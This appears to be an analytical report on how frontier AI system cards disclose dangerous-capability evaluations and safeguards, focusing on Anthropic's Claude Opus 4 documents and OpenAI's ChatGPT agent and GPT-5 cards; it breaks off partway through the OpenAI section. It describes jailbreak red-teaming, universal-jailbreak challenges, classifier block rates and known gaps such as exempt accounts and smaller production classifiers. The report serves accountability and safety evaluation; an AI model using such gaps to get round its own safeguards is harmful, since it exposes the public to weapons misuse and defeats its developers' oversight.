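# What frontier AI system cards say about dangerous capabilities and about safeguards

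## What system cards report and how their detail can be compared

When an artificial intelligence company releases a new model, it may publish a system card describing what the model can do, which risks the company looked for and what it has done about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable ("frontier") models, all publish such documents, though Google calls its version a model card. For the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyber attacks, the most important parts of a card are those on capability evaluations and safeguards. Capability evaluations test what the model can do in these areas. Safeguards are the measures that keep people from misusing or stealing the model, such as refusal training, output filters, account checks and security controls.

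An outsider judging a release needs evidence about both the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen may be acceptable to release if its safeguards work, and a reader can only tell whether they work if the company reports on them in some detail. Whether companies report as much about safeguards as about capabilities depends on the company, the risk domain and the type of safeguard claim, so a comparison needs a common measure.

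### From model card to system card

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces the model card, which preceded the system card, to a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a short document to accompany a trained model, describing the model, its intended use, its evaluation data and ethical considerations. OpenAI expanded the form in its GPT-4 card, where it described the safety problems it had found and the steps it took before release, and acknowledged that its mitigations were limited and in some cases brittle. The GPT-4o card added a scorecard with a risk rating for each domain. With o1, OpenAI also warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on risk, since better prompting or further training could bring out more ability.

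By then the system card also served to justify the release publicly. Samadi reads frontier cards as, in effect, safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. On this view, a card is strong when an outsider can follow the steps from a measured ability to a safeguard and then to the remaining risk.

Google DeepMind spreads this material over several documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, it published a short model card, a separate report under its safety framework and a supplement on methods. According to the model card, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any critical capability level, but the framework report is where Google defines those levels and explains how it assessed the model against them. A fair comparison would cover everything a company publishes in support of a release, since comparing model cards alone would make Google look less forthcoming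 than it is.

### How a capability threshold triggers safeguards

Each of the three companies makes its release decisions under a standing safety framework. These frameworks centre on what Anthropic has described as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with such policies in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them use capability thresholds.

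The thresholds for biological weapons matter most here because they were the first ones the companies said their models might have reached. Their wording is similar in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company | Threshold | Ability that counts | What must follow |
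|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | The "ASL-3" safeguards, a package of protections against misuse and against theft of the model |
| OpenAI | High (biological and chemical) | Giving novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and security controls during development |
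| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | Giving actors with low to medium resources uplift (extra success at a harmful task) that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A review of the remaining risk, including a safety case, before external release, and a recommended level of security |

None of these definitions contains a number, and the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" leave room for judgement. OpenAI describes the decision that a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgement, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

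OpenAI's framework shows how the "then" half works in practice. Staff list the ways severe harm could occur and choose safeguards against each. For every safeguard, they also choose how to measure its efficacy and set a threshold it must meet. They collect the results in a Safeguards Report, with an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limitations. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's reviewers follow a similar process and may also consider how widely the company will deploy the model and whether a rival already offers a similar one with weaker protections.

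In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future levels of ability, which it had found too rigid, and instead described the sort of argument a developer should be able to make. It also introduced risk reports, which cover the overall risk from its models and appear every three to six months instead of with each release. The older protections against known kinds of weapons remain. In version 3.4, effective July 2026, Anthropic committed to keeping classifiers (separate models that flag or block harmful exchanges) at least as robust as its first ones. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

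The companies' frameworks also include promises about what they will publish, and these require more detail about capabilities than about safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and the capability evaluations for each category of risk it tracks. For a model beyond the High threshold, it also promises "information about safeguards we have implemented". It may redact or summarise either, but it does not promise to publish the efficacy measurements in its internal Safeguards Report. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has a milder form of the same imbalance. A risk report must include capability evaluations and their results, but for safeguards it must include "discussion of their effectiveness". A company could keep either promise while publishing dozens of figures on what its model can do and none on how well its safeguards work.

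### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can show either that a model lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe even if it has them. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of the companies' claims, starts from this distinction, and the companies' frameworks base their release rules on it. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, but it needed the ASL-3 safeguards in place to deploy one that had passed a threshold. Google DeepMind accepts a model that has reached none of its capability levels, reasoning that such a model should be unable to contribute much to severe harm. If a model has reached one, the company must judge that the risk remaining after safeguards and security measures is acceptable.

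Until the spring of 2025, the companies argued that their models were not capable enough to pose severe risks. OpenAI wrote in April of that year that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence, because even the most advanced ones, tested without safeguards, had not been capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks. That changed within four months. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. As Samadi recounts, the company had not determined that the model crossed the CBRN threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI said in June that its models were approaching its High threshold for biology, and it applied the corresponding safeguards to ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Google DeepMind made a similar announcement about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, as did xAI about Grok 4. All four companies said only that their models might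 have dangerous biological capabilities.

The change made information about safeguards more important to readers of system cards. If a model cannot help with a weapon, its safeguards hardly matter for that risk, because a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block) would gain the attacker nothing. Once the company concedes that the model may be able to help, the case for release depends on the safeguards. They have to prevent attackers from misusing the model through the company's own service and from stealing its weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone with the hardware run the model and remove its protections.

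AI Lab Watch, one critic of the companies, found the early evidence for the new argument uneven. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their classifier-based safeguards and decent evidence that these were robust, though not a full safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing, and had not even said that it used classifiers to block harmful output. AI Lab Watch had also judged that the companies' earlier test reports failed to support their claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, so in its view the problem of weak evidence began before the argument changed in the summer of 2025.

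### Design, effectiveness and sufficiency

A company can make different kinds of claims about its safeguards. A design claim is about what a safeguard is and how it works. An effectiveness claim is about how well it works, and may or may not include a measurement. A sufficiency claim is that the safeguards together reduce the risk enough to release the model.

The companies' 2025 statements, as reported by AI Lab Watch, include design, effectiveness and sufficiency claims with little supporting detail. xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" against weapons-related abuse, a design claim that doesn't explain what the filters are. Anthropic described itself as highly protected against most attempts to steal its model weights, including attempts by organised criminals. This effectiveness claim is fairly specific because it names the attackers, but no measurement supports it. OpenAI stated that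 it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It did not add which kinds of attacker it could stop from stealing the weights, so on weight theft it offered little more than a sufficiency claim.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. A system card can describe a classifier in detail even if the classifier fails half the time. A high block rate (the share of harmful test items that a safeguard stops) does not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that also depends on how often people attempt misuse and how much damage one success would do. Google DeepMind lists both factors as considerations, along with the effectiveness of the safeguards.

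### What a refusal rate measures

The part of a card under the heading "safeguards" may consist largely of refusal rates: the share of harmful requests that the model declines to answer. A refusal is something the model does because of its training. The classifiers around a deployed model are different pieces of software. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page a plan from October 2024 that shows how much machinery can surround the model:

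- access controls, which fit the protections to the type of user and let vetted partners work with looser ones;
- real-time classifiers, which read each prompt and score the answer while the model is still writing it;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model;
- detection of new jailbreaks after the fact, with procedures for patching them quickly.

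The four layers do not include training the model to refuse. OpenAI's framework similarly separates a model's refusals and resistance to jailbreaks from monitoring that catches malicious users when the model does not refuse.

Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests to a model without its classifiers, and it refuses 990. The refusal rate is 99 per cent, regardless of how many of the other ten answers the classifiers would have stopped. If an attacker then finds a jailbreak that defeats the refusal training, the model could give up to 1,000 harmful answers that only the classifiers can stop. The published refusal rate does not show how many they would stop.

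xAI's account of Grok 4 had this gap. According to AI Lab Watch, the company reported that the model answered 0 per cent of harmful requests by default and 1 per cent under a jailbreak, in both cases without its filters. It gave no figure for the filters.

Refusal rates provide some evidence about safeguards. Google DeepMind suggests in its framework that the refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks may together imply that attackers are unlikely to get around the protections. That inference is reasonable if testers attacked the complete system, including its classifiers, with skill and persistence, but much weaker if they sent plain requests to the model alone. Capability evaluations often use a third configuration. OpenAI, for example, runs them on a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. One card can therefore contain figures from three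 different systems, and a reader who misses this may treat a score from one and a refusal rate from another as describing the same system.

### Eight questions for any claim

Complaints about missing detail are common in the literature on AI assurance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or shows whether its conclusions generalise and whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. They want audit findings to carry explicit assumptions and conditions of validity, so that a finding lapses when those conditions no longer hold. Eight questions turn such complaints into a yardstick that works for capability findings and safeguard claims alike:

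1. Which version of the model or system did the company test?
2. By what method?
3. On how many trials?
4. Against what baseline?
5. With what result, and with what uncertainty?
6. Against what pass mark?
7. What would change the conclusion?
8. Who outside the company checked it?

A company can answer each question fully, partly or not at all. Some questions have to be adapted for safeguards. The number of trials may be the number of attack prompts, or the number of people and hours spent on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. The natural baseline for a classifier is the result of the same attacks with the classifier switched off. A result should include false positives, the legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks, since a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect block rate. A new jailbreak or an update to the model might change the conclusion.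 Design claims inherently leave most of the questions unanswered, so a card can describe its safeguards at length and still answer few of them.

Take an invented model, Heron. Its card contains this capability finding: "We gave the release version of Heron, retrained so that it does not refuse, 200 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, with one attempt at each. It answered 61% correctly (95% confidence interval 54–68%). Twelve virologists averaged 45%. We had set 50% in advance as our level of concern." On safeguards the card states: "Our classifiers block the great majority of harmful biological requests. Outside red-teamers found no universal jailbreak, and we are confident that the remaining risk is acceptable." (A jailbreak is universal if it works across most questions in a domain.)

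| Question | Capability finding | Safeguard claim |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Fully: release version, retrained not to refuse | Not at all |
| Method | Fully: multiple-choice questions on a stated topic | Partly: red-teaming, with no account of the attacks |
| Trials | Fully: 200 questions, one attempt each | Not at all |
| Baseline | Fully: twelve virologists, 45% | Not at all |
| Result and uncertainty | Fully: 61%, interval 54–68% | Partly: "the great majority", with no figure |
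| Pass mark | Fully: 50%, set in advance | Not at all |
| What would change the conclusion | Not at all | Not at all |
| Outside check | Not at all | Partly: outside testers, without names or a report |

The safeguard claim rates higher than the capability claim on outside checking but lower on nearly everything else. The card shows that even the lower end of Heron's interval is above the company's level of concern, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers miss one harmful request in five or one in ten thousand. These ratings measure only disclosure. Heron's classifiers may be excellent, and multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to how much the model could help a novice in a laboratory.

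## Claude Opus 4: a long system card and a redacted safeguards report

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic deployed with its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic made its case for the release in three documents. The *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, and is mostly about what they can do and how they behave. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the new measures against misuse and theft. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, contains the evidence that the measures against misuse work.

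The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that rates AI companies on safety, counted 122 pages in the system card and 25 in the deployment report. It counted 36 pages on severe risks in the system card, 16 of which contain the biological and chemical tests. Anthropic therefore wrote more pages about preventing the biological misuse of Opus 4 than about the model's biological ability, but nearly all of the material on prevention is in the deployment report.

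### What the card reports about biological ability

Anthropic designed most of its biology tests to rule danger out: if a model scores below a set mark, it lacks the ability in question. A few tests have a higher bar, and a model that clears it probably does have the ability. The main tests for the CBRN-3 threshold were these:

| Test | Baseline | Level of concern | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|---|
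| Uplift trial: people plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Group with internet only: 25% | Uplift of 5 times or more; 2.8 times or less is acceptable | 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks for the model working as an agent | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 0.83 and 0.72 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts: 22.1% | The experts' average | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
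| 33 questions on biological weapons | Experts with doctorates in the field | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of questions | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade suppliers' screening | Earlier Claude models | A complete, workable design for at least one of ten pathogens | Not reached |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory skills | Human scores | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

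In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write their plans. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25 per cent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 and the Opus 4 group 63, each plus or minus 11 to 13 points. Opus 4's uplift was therefore below the lower of the two marks, and every participant's plan had critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result too close to the mark to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

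One of the virology tasks could support a more worrying conclusion. Opus 4's "max of 5" score, apparently the best of five attempts, was 0.83, above the 80 per cent threshold for ruling the ability in. Anthropic concluded only that the result had increased its concern. An outsider could use the company's figures to argue that it was too cautious about the first test or too relaxed about this one.

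Anthropic made its final judgement holistically and applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It ruled out the next level, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, partly because an outside expert who used the model for two days found it not much better than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to the earlier protections if later work showed that the model was below the CBRN-3 threshold.

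The card has gaps on the capability side too. Anthropic ran no chemical, nuclear or radiological tests of its own. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic doesn't publish the results. It also withheld some thresholds and scores for CBRN tests as too sensitive, though it shared the complete assessment with its outside testers. The American and British government AI institutes examined Opus 4 before release, but the card reports only which subjects they covered. Anthropic admitted that it did not know how uplift in a written exercise translates to the real world. Its best estimates came from a probabilistic model that the card mentions but does not describe.

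### The classifiers' small place in the card

Most of the card's "Safeguards results" chapter concerns the model's own behaviour. Anthropic sent Opus 4 tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests on many subjects, and it gave a harmless response to 98.43 per cent of them. With the ASL-3 safeguards switched on, the figure was 98.76 per cent. The difference is small because the safeguards cover only a narrow range of subjects. When Anthropic repeated the biology requests with the safeguards on, they blocked every harmful response.

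This comparison has the right baseline, but the requests were single, simple prompts without jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, the chapter reports a standard benchmark that Anthropic deliberately ran without the ASL-3 safeguards and that did not focus on CBRN. At least one attack worked on 18.21 per cent of the prompts in the model's ordinary mode, and on 2.24 per cent when it reasoned at greater length. Opus 4 refused only 0.07 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but that test also left out the classifiers, so it does not show how often the complete product would refuse a biologist's harmless requests.

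### The layers of protection

The companion documents describe a series of barriers, each meant to catch what the previous one misses. The first is the model's training to refuse, which earlier Claude models also had. Real-time classifiers, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, operate around the model.

To build the classifiers, Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that lists prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that may be legitimate but bear on its threat models (accounts of who might do harm and how). It used these lists to generate artificial prompts and answers of each type, then trained language models on the examples to block harmful exchanges and allow the rest. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

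A second set of classifiers runs offline, after the conversation. No user is waiting for them, so they can be larger and slower and should catch more. They run too late to stop an answer, but they can show how often the real-time classifiers fail and how often they block legitimate work.

Anthropic also runs a bug bounty that pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how well it works and how widely it applies. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the top rate. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks being sold and for leaked access keys, particularly those of customers exempt from the classifiers.

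Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can adjust the classifiers, usually within one to ten days. A more fundamental weakness might need a new kind of defence, which could take weeks or months. Some customers with legitimate reasons to work on dangerous biology can apply to use the model without the real-time classifiers. Staff manually check that the organisation is genuine, has basic security and has kept to the usage policy. They can switch the classifiers back on if they suspect misuse.

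To protect the model's weights from theft, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for the ASL-3 release. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires. Company devices run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, Anthropic expects that this limit will eventually make copying them so slow that its staff would notice a theft before it was complete. In May 2025, Anthropic described this control as preliminary.

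Anthropic listed the attackers it meant to stop, including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It excluded states that target the company specifically, and employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The document gives the number of security controls but no measured results showing how well any of them work. It also says that 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's staff worked on security or something close to it, when the company's standard had anticipated 5 to 10 per cent. Anthropic mentions simulated attacks and outside audits that led to important suggestions, but gives no findings from either.

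### How Anthropic read its own standard

Anthropic's policy required measures that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The policy did not specify how many hours of red-teaming the safeguards had to withstand, how much access the testers should have, or what would count as a failure.

Anthropic considered a numerical target but adopted a "largely qualitative" reading instead. It argued that nobody has solid statistics on people using AI to build CBRN weapons, so it could not confidently estimate the chance of a catastrophe or the expected damage. Under the qualitative reading, the company had to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals acquire and use these weapons, and put significant obstacles in their way. It counted only the harm AI would add to what attackers could do with the tools of 2023.

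Anthropic acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, as requiring protection against every path to harm, including unlikely ones, or safeguards that never fail. It rejected both readings, arguing that the policy provided for fixing safeguards after they fail and called for measures in proportion to the risk. It also noted that when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were so common that almost anyone could use one, and it understood its task as ending that situation.

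Rejecting perfect safeguards as the standard is reasonable, since no system would qualify, but "significant obstacles" is a much lower standard. Under the policy's criterion for red-teaming, the tests had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to extract seriously harmful information consistently, which depends on how often attackers would still succeed. Safeguards could pose a significant obstacle by making jailbreaks much harder to find than before and still leave attackers a fair chance. Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, and under its interpretation no particular test result would clearly count as a failure.

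Anthropic chose which path to obstruct because it had concluded, after consulting biosecurity experts, that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. That novice would need a universal jailbreak that doesn't make the answers worse, and the classifiers are mainly meant to make such jailbreaks rare. Anthropic conceded that a novice might instead get a good plan from the model quickly and carry it out without further help. It wasn't confident about how likely this was and left such cases out of its main analysis, though it thought the safeguards would reduce the risk from them too.

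### Tests with human attackers

The largest body of evidence comes from a public challenge Anthropic ran before the release. Participants tried to get a model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told them how complete each answer was. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four passed all eight. They took about 50 hours on average, and none took fewer than an estimated 33. Once they had seven answers, they needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

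The result supports the claim that universal jailbreaks are hard to find. It also shows that several hundred people could get one harmful answer, which Anthropic did not set out to prevent. The company's report omits the number of people who tried the first question and failed, so readers can't calculate the overall success rate.

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make the model less useful to an attacker. It counted the important details in answers from successful jailbreaks and in those from a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and the helpful-only answers 7.0. But participants moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing score, as Anthropic pointed out, which makes the difference weaker evidence for its argument. The jailbroken answers averaged only half a point above the pass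 mark, as one would expect if participants stopped once they passed. Anthropic described the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher, although the jailbroken answers scored higher on one question.

In an earlier study without a public challenge, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak.

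Neither group attacked the system that customers received. The classifiers in production are smaller than the ones in the public challenge, and Anthropic tuned them to block fewer legitimate requests, so they may be easier to defeat. Anthropic stated this limitation and added that real attackers might need answers to easier questions than those in the tests, and that as classifiers became common, people would get better at attacking them. The challenge was about chemical weapons, while the deployed classifiers were for biological ones.

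The deployment report gives much less detail about human attacks on the near-final system. Testers in the bug bounty and other red-teaming found "several" ways to extract information of concern. In most cases the answers were far worse than an unprotected model's, but "this has varied". Anthropic said it had effective remedies for all the weaknesses. It didn't give the number of testers, the hours they spent or the quality of their best answers, although it supplied these figures for the older classifiers.

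### Automated tests of the release candidate

Anthropic relied more on automated tests for the near-final classifiers. It first checked whether they recognised a broad range of biological questions. They blocked 64.6 per cent of the questions in WMDP, a public proxy for knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, and 72.3 per cent of those in the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory virology at expert level. They blocked 100 per cent of the material from Anthropic's own trial on planning an attack.

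Anthropic had not aimed for 100 per cent, so the first two figures may be better than they look. The public sets exclude the most hazardous questions, and a classifier with a narrow target should let some of the remaining questions through. But without a stated target, nobody can tell whether 64.6 per cent is too low or too high. The perfect score on the internal material is more relevant to the threat, but the report does not give the number of items tested.

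Anthropic then tested the classifiers against jailbreaks. It altered 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques to make 10,000 prompts, leaving out alterations so complex that even an unrestricted model could not have answered. The classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of the prompts or the answers to them, so about 30 got through. This rate applies only to known techniques on those 25 questions, and attackers can invent new techniques.

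Another comparison is relevant to the worry about smaller classifiers. Anthropic collected attacks from outside testing of an early version and kept those that had drawn out at least half the detail of an unrestricted answer. The older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, scored 93.1 per cent on this set, and the release candidate scored 98.3 per cent. This is decent evidence that the new classifiers were no weaker against known attacks. It can't replace a new round of human testing, because the attackers wrote those prompts against a different system and had no chance to adapt to this one.

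### Repairs, and a forecast

Anthropic's argument also depends on how quickly it can repair the classifiers, since it didn't claim they would stay effective indefinitely. To test this, it split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming by date into an older and a newer half. It had language models write many variations on the attacks in the older half, trained a classifier on the results, and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days.

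Dividing the prompts by date was sensible, because a repaired classifier also has to handle later attacks in practice. But both halves came from the same red-teaming data, and Anthropic noted elsewhere that the technique helps less against attacks that differ from those already seen.

The repair also made the classifier wrongly block more of a set of graduate-level biology questions, 21.5 per cent instead of 17.9. Anthropic thought that adding harmless biology to the training data could reduce this. These are the only false-positive rates in the deployment report, and they come from a research experiment. For the product, Anthropic said only that it had reduced false positives significantly and expected them to affect a narrow range of use.

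Based on all this evidence, Anthropic forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten (36 to 73 days a year). It expected even these jailbreaks to weaken the model's answers somewhat. Anthropic said that jailbreaks are hard to find, that few people have a motive to look for them, and that it would notice and respond quickly, but it gave no calculation leading from these reasons to the forecast.

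The forecast is still the most useful statement in the three documents about whether the safeguards are sufficient, because events could prove it wrong. It is reassuring if novices need help for months, as assumed, because they would keep losing access as Anthropic fixed each vulnerability. But if a novice could get a complete plan in an afternoon, one vulnerability would be enough, even if Anthropic fixed it soon afterwards.

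Anthropic considered six other routes, including a jailbreak that the attacker finds alone or buys on the black market, a misused exemption, stolen weights, and a series of innocent-looking questions. It judged each one unlikely and briefly argued why, but gave no estimates.

### The small uplift trial in Appendix C

One experiment measured what an attacker would gain from a successful jailbreak. Anthropic recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology and divided them into three groups of eight. Each person had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. The first group had only internet search, the second had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

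The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group, and inferred that this jailbreak makes the model's answers much worse.

The design is close to ideal for the question because it measures how much the model helps a person, not the share of prompts blocked. But the trial was very small, and with eight people per group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. The jailbreak group also had technical trouble at the start, so it received three days instead of the two the others had. The extra day should have helped, which makes the group's poor result more convincing, unless it lost more than a day to the technical trouble. Anthropic called the results preliminary and warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would have the same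 effect.

### What Anthropic withheld, and why

The public deployment report opens with three reasons for redaction: the internal version contains proprietary company information, details that could help threat actors, and preliminary analyses that Anthropic was still refining. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a separate section on publication and redactions in its rules for risk reports.

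An appendix lists the seven criteria of the ASL-3 deployment standard and points to the evidence for each. The evidence for two of them is not public. The first is threat modelling, which required Anthropic to make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways people could misuse the system catastrophically. The public report summarizes this work, but Anthropic kept the details internal. It explained in the companion document that it did not want to make misuse more likely by describing the threats that concerned it most.

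The second is the protection of models that run on the systems of partners such as cloud providers. Anthropic documented this internally, citing confidentiality. The companion document briefly states that the classifiers and access rules are the same everywhere, but that monitoring and rapid response differ in some technical details.

The gap in threat modelling matters more, because Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, its choice of the 25 test questions and its tolerance for one bad day in five or ten all follow from its view of what a novice would have to do. Readers can check the arithmetic of the block rates, but they have to trust Anthropic that the questions were the right ones.

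Other useful figures are missing, including the false-positive rate of the deployed classifiers and the number of jailbreaks that testers found in the near-final system. Anthropic didn't say whether it had cut them from the public version.

### The yardstick applied

The answers to the previous section's eight questions differ for the model's biological ability, the classifiers and the security of the weights. In the table, the capability finding comes from the uplift trial, and the information on safeguards comes from all three documents.

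| Question | Biological uplift trial | Classifiers | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Fully: Opus 4 with safeguards removed | Fully: older classifiers for the large human tests, release candidate for the automated ones | Partly: the controls in place at launch, some of them preliminary |
| Method | Fully: controlled trial, graded against a rubric | Partly: types of test, with few details of the attacks | Partly: audits and simulated attacks, without an account of them |
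| Trials | Fully: 8–10 people per group | Partly: 10,000 prompts from 25 questions, but no hours or numbers for the latest red-teaming | Not at all |
| Baseline | Fully: internet-only group, 25% | Partly: older classifiers in one test, an unprotected model in others | Not at all |
| Result and uncertainty | Fully: 63%, give or take 13 points | Partly: many rates, none with a margin of error | Not at all |
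| Pass mark | Fully: 2.8 and 5 times | Not at all: "significant obstacles" | Partly: a list of attackers to stop |
| What would change the conclusion | Partly: further testing | Partly: seven kinds of change to watch for, without numbers | Partly: regular reviews of the threats |
| Outside check | Partly: Deloitte graded the plans | Partly: outside attackers, but no independent report | Partly: audits, without their findings |

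Anthropic answered at least part of nearly every question about the classifiers. It promised to watch for seven kinds of change, including new evidence about how long an attacker needs the model and signs that jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty pays. If one of these could seriously weaken its argument, a named official must investigate and act within 30 days. Anthropic made no comparable list for the capability findings in its card.

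The biggest gap between the capability reporting and the classifier reporting is the pass mark. Anthropic said what level of uplift would concern it, so readers could see that 2.53 was close to 2.8. It never said what block rate would have stopped the release, so readers cannot tell whether 99.7 per cent was comfortably or barely enough.

The evidence for the security of the weights is the weakest of the three and consists mostly of claims about how the security is designed. Anthropic believed that theft would be very challenging for the vast majority of attackers, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

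## ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: biological safeguards inside the system card

OpenAI began to rely on safeguards two months after Anthropic did, and it put the evidence for them in the system cards themselves. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, covers a product that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) followed on 7 August. GPT-5 is a family of models, but in this section "GPT-5" means its main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, to which the High rating in biology and chemistry applies.

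Both cards contain biological capability tests and a chapter on safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. OpenAI describes that chapter as a public summary of its internal Safeguards Report, without details that might help an attacker.

### Biology tests with no mark for "High"

OpenAI ran some of the tests itself, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran others. OpenAI charts most of the scores from its own tests and compares them with human baselines in the text. The comparison model is usually o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April 2025, which the company had not treated as High.

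| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers on five stages of making a biological threat | None | Above 20% at each stage | Some success at all five stages |
| 350 virology questions with images | Average 40%; median expert 22.1% on the harder version used for GPT-5 | Above 40%, no better than earlier models | Above 22.1% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | 19 scientists with doctorates: median 42%, consensus 54% | Below both, but the best model so far | Below both |
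| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | Experts with doctorates: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two | Between the two |
| TroubleshootingBench: 156 questions on 52 unpublished protocols | 12 experts with doctorates: 80th percentile 36.4% | Not used | One point above o3 |
| SecureBio: Virology Capabilities Test | Experts: 22.6% | Answered 10 control questions, failed 15 hard ones | 41.4% (o3: 42.0%) |
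| SecureBio: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Experts: 30.8% | Below o3 on 10 questions | 53.7% (o3: 58.3%) |
| SecureBio: Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Experts: 32.4% | Below o3 on 10 questions | 48.0% (o3: 49.2%) |
| SecureBio: World-Class Biology | None | 4 of 10 hard questions (o3: 1.5) | 47.6% (o3: 44.1%) |

SecureBio ran each GPT-5 test ten times, and OpenAI reports the spread of scores. The results for ChatGPT agent are less reliable. SecureBio entered its questions into the product by hand, and partway through, the agent stopped making long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on the pathogen and molecular biology questions therefore probably understate its abilities.

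OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that had no refusal training. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students with laboratory experience, but found that its mistakes could still waste months of a semi-experienced attacker's work and thousands of dollars.

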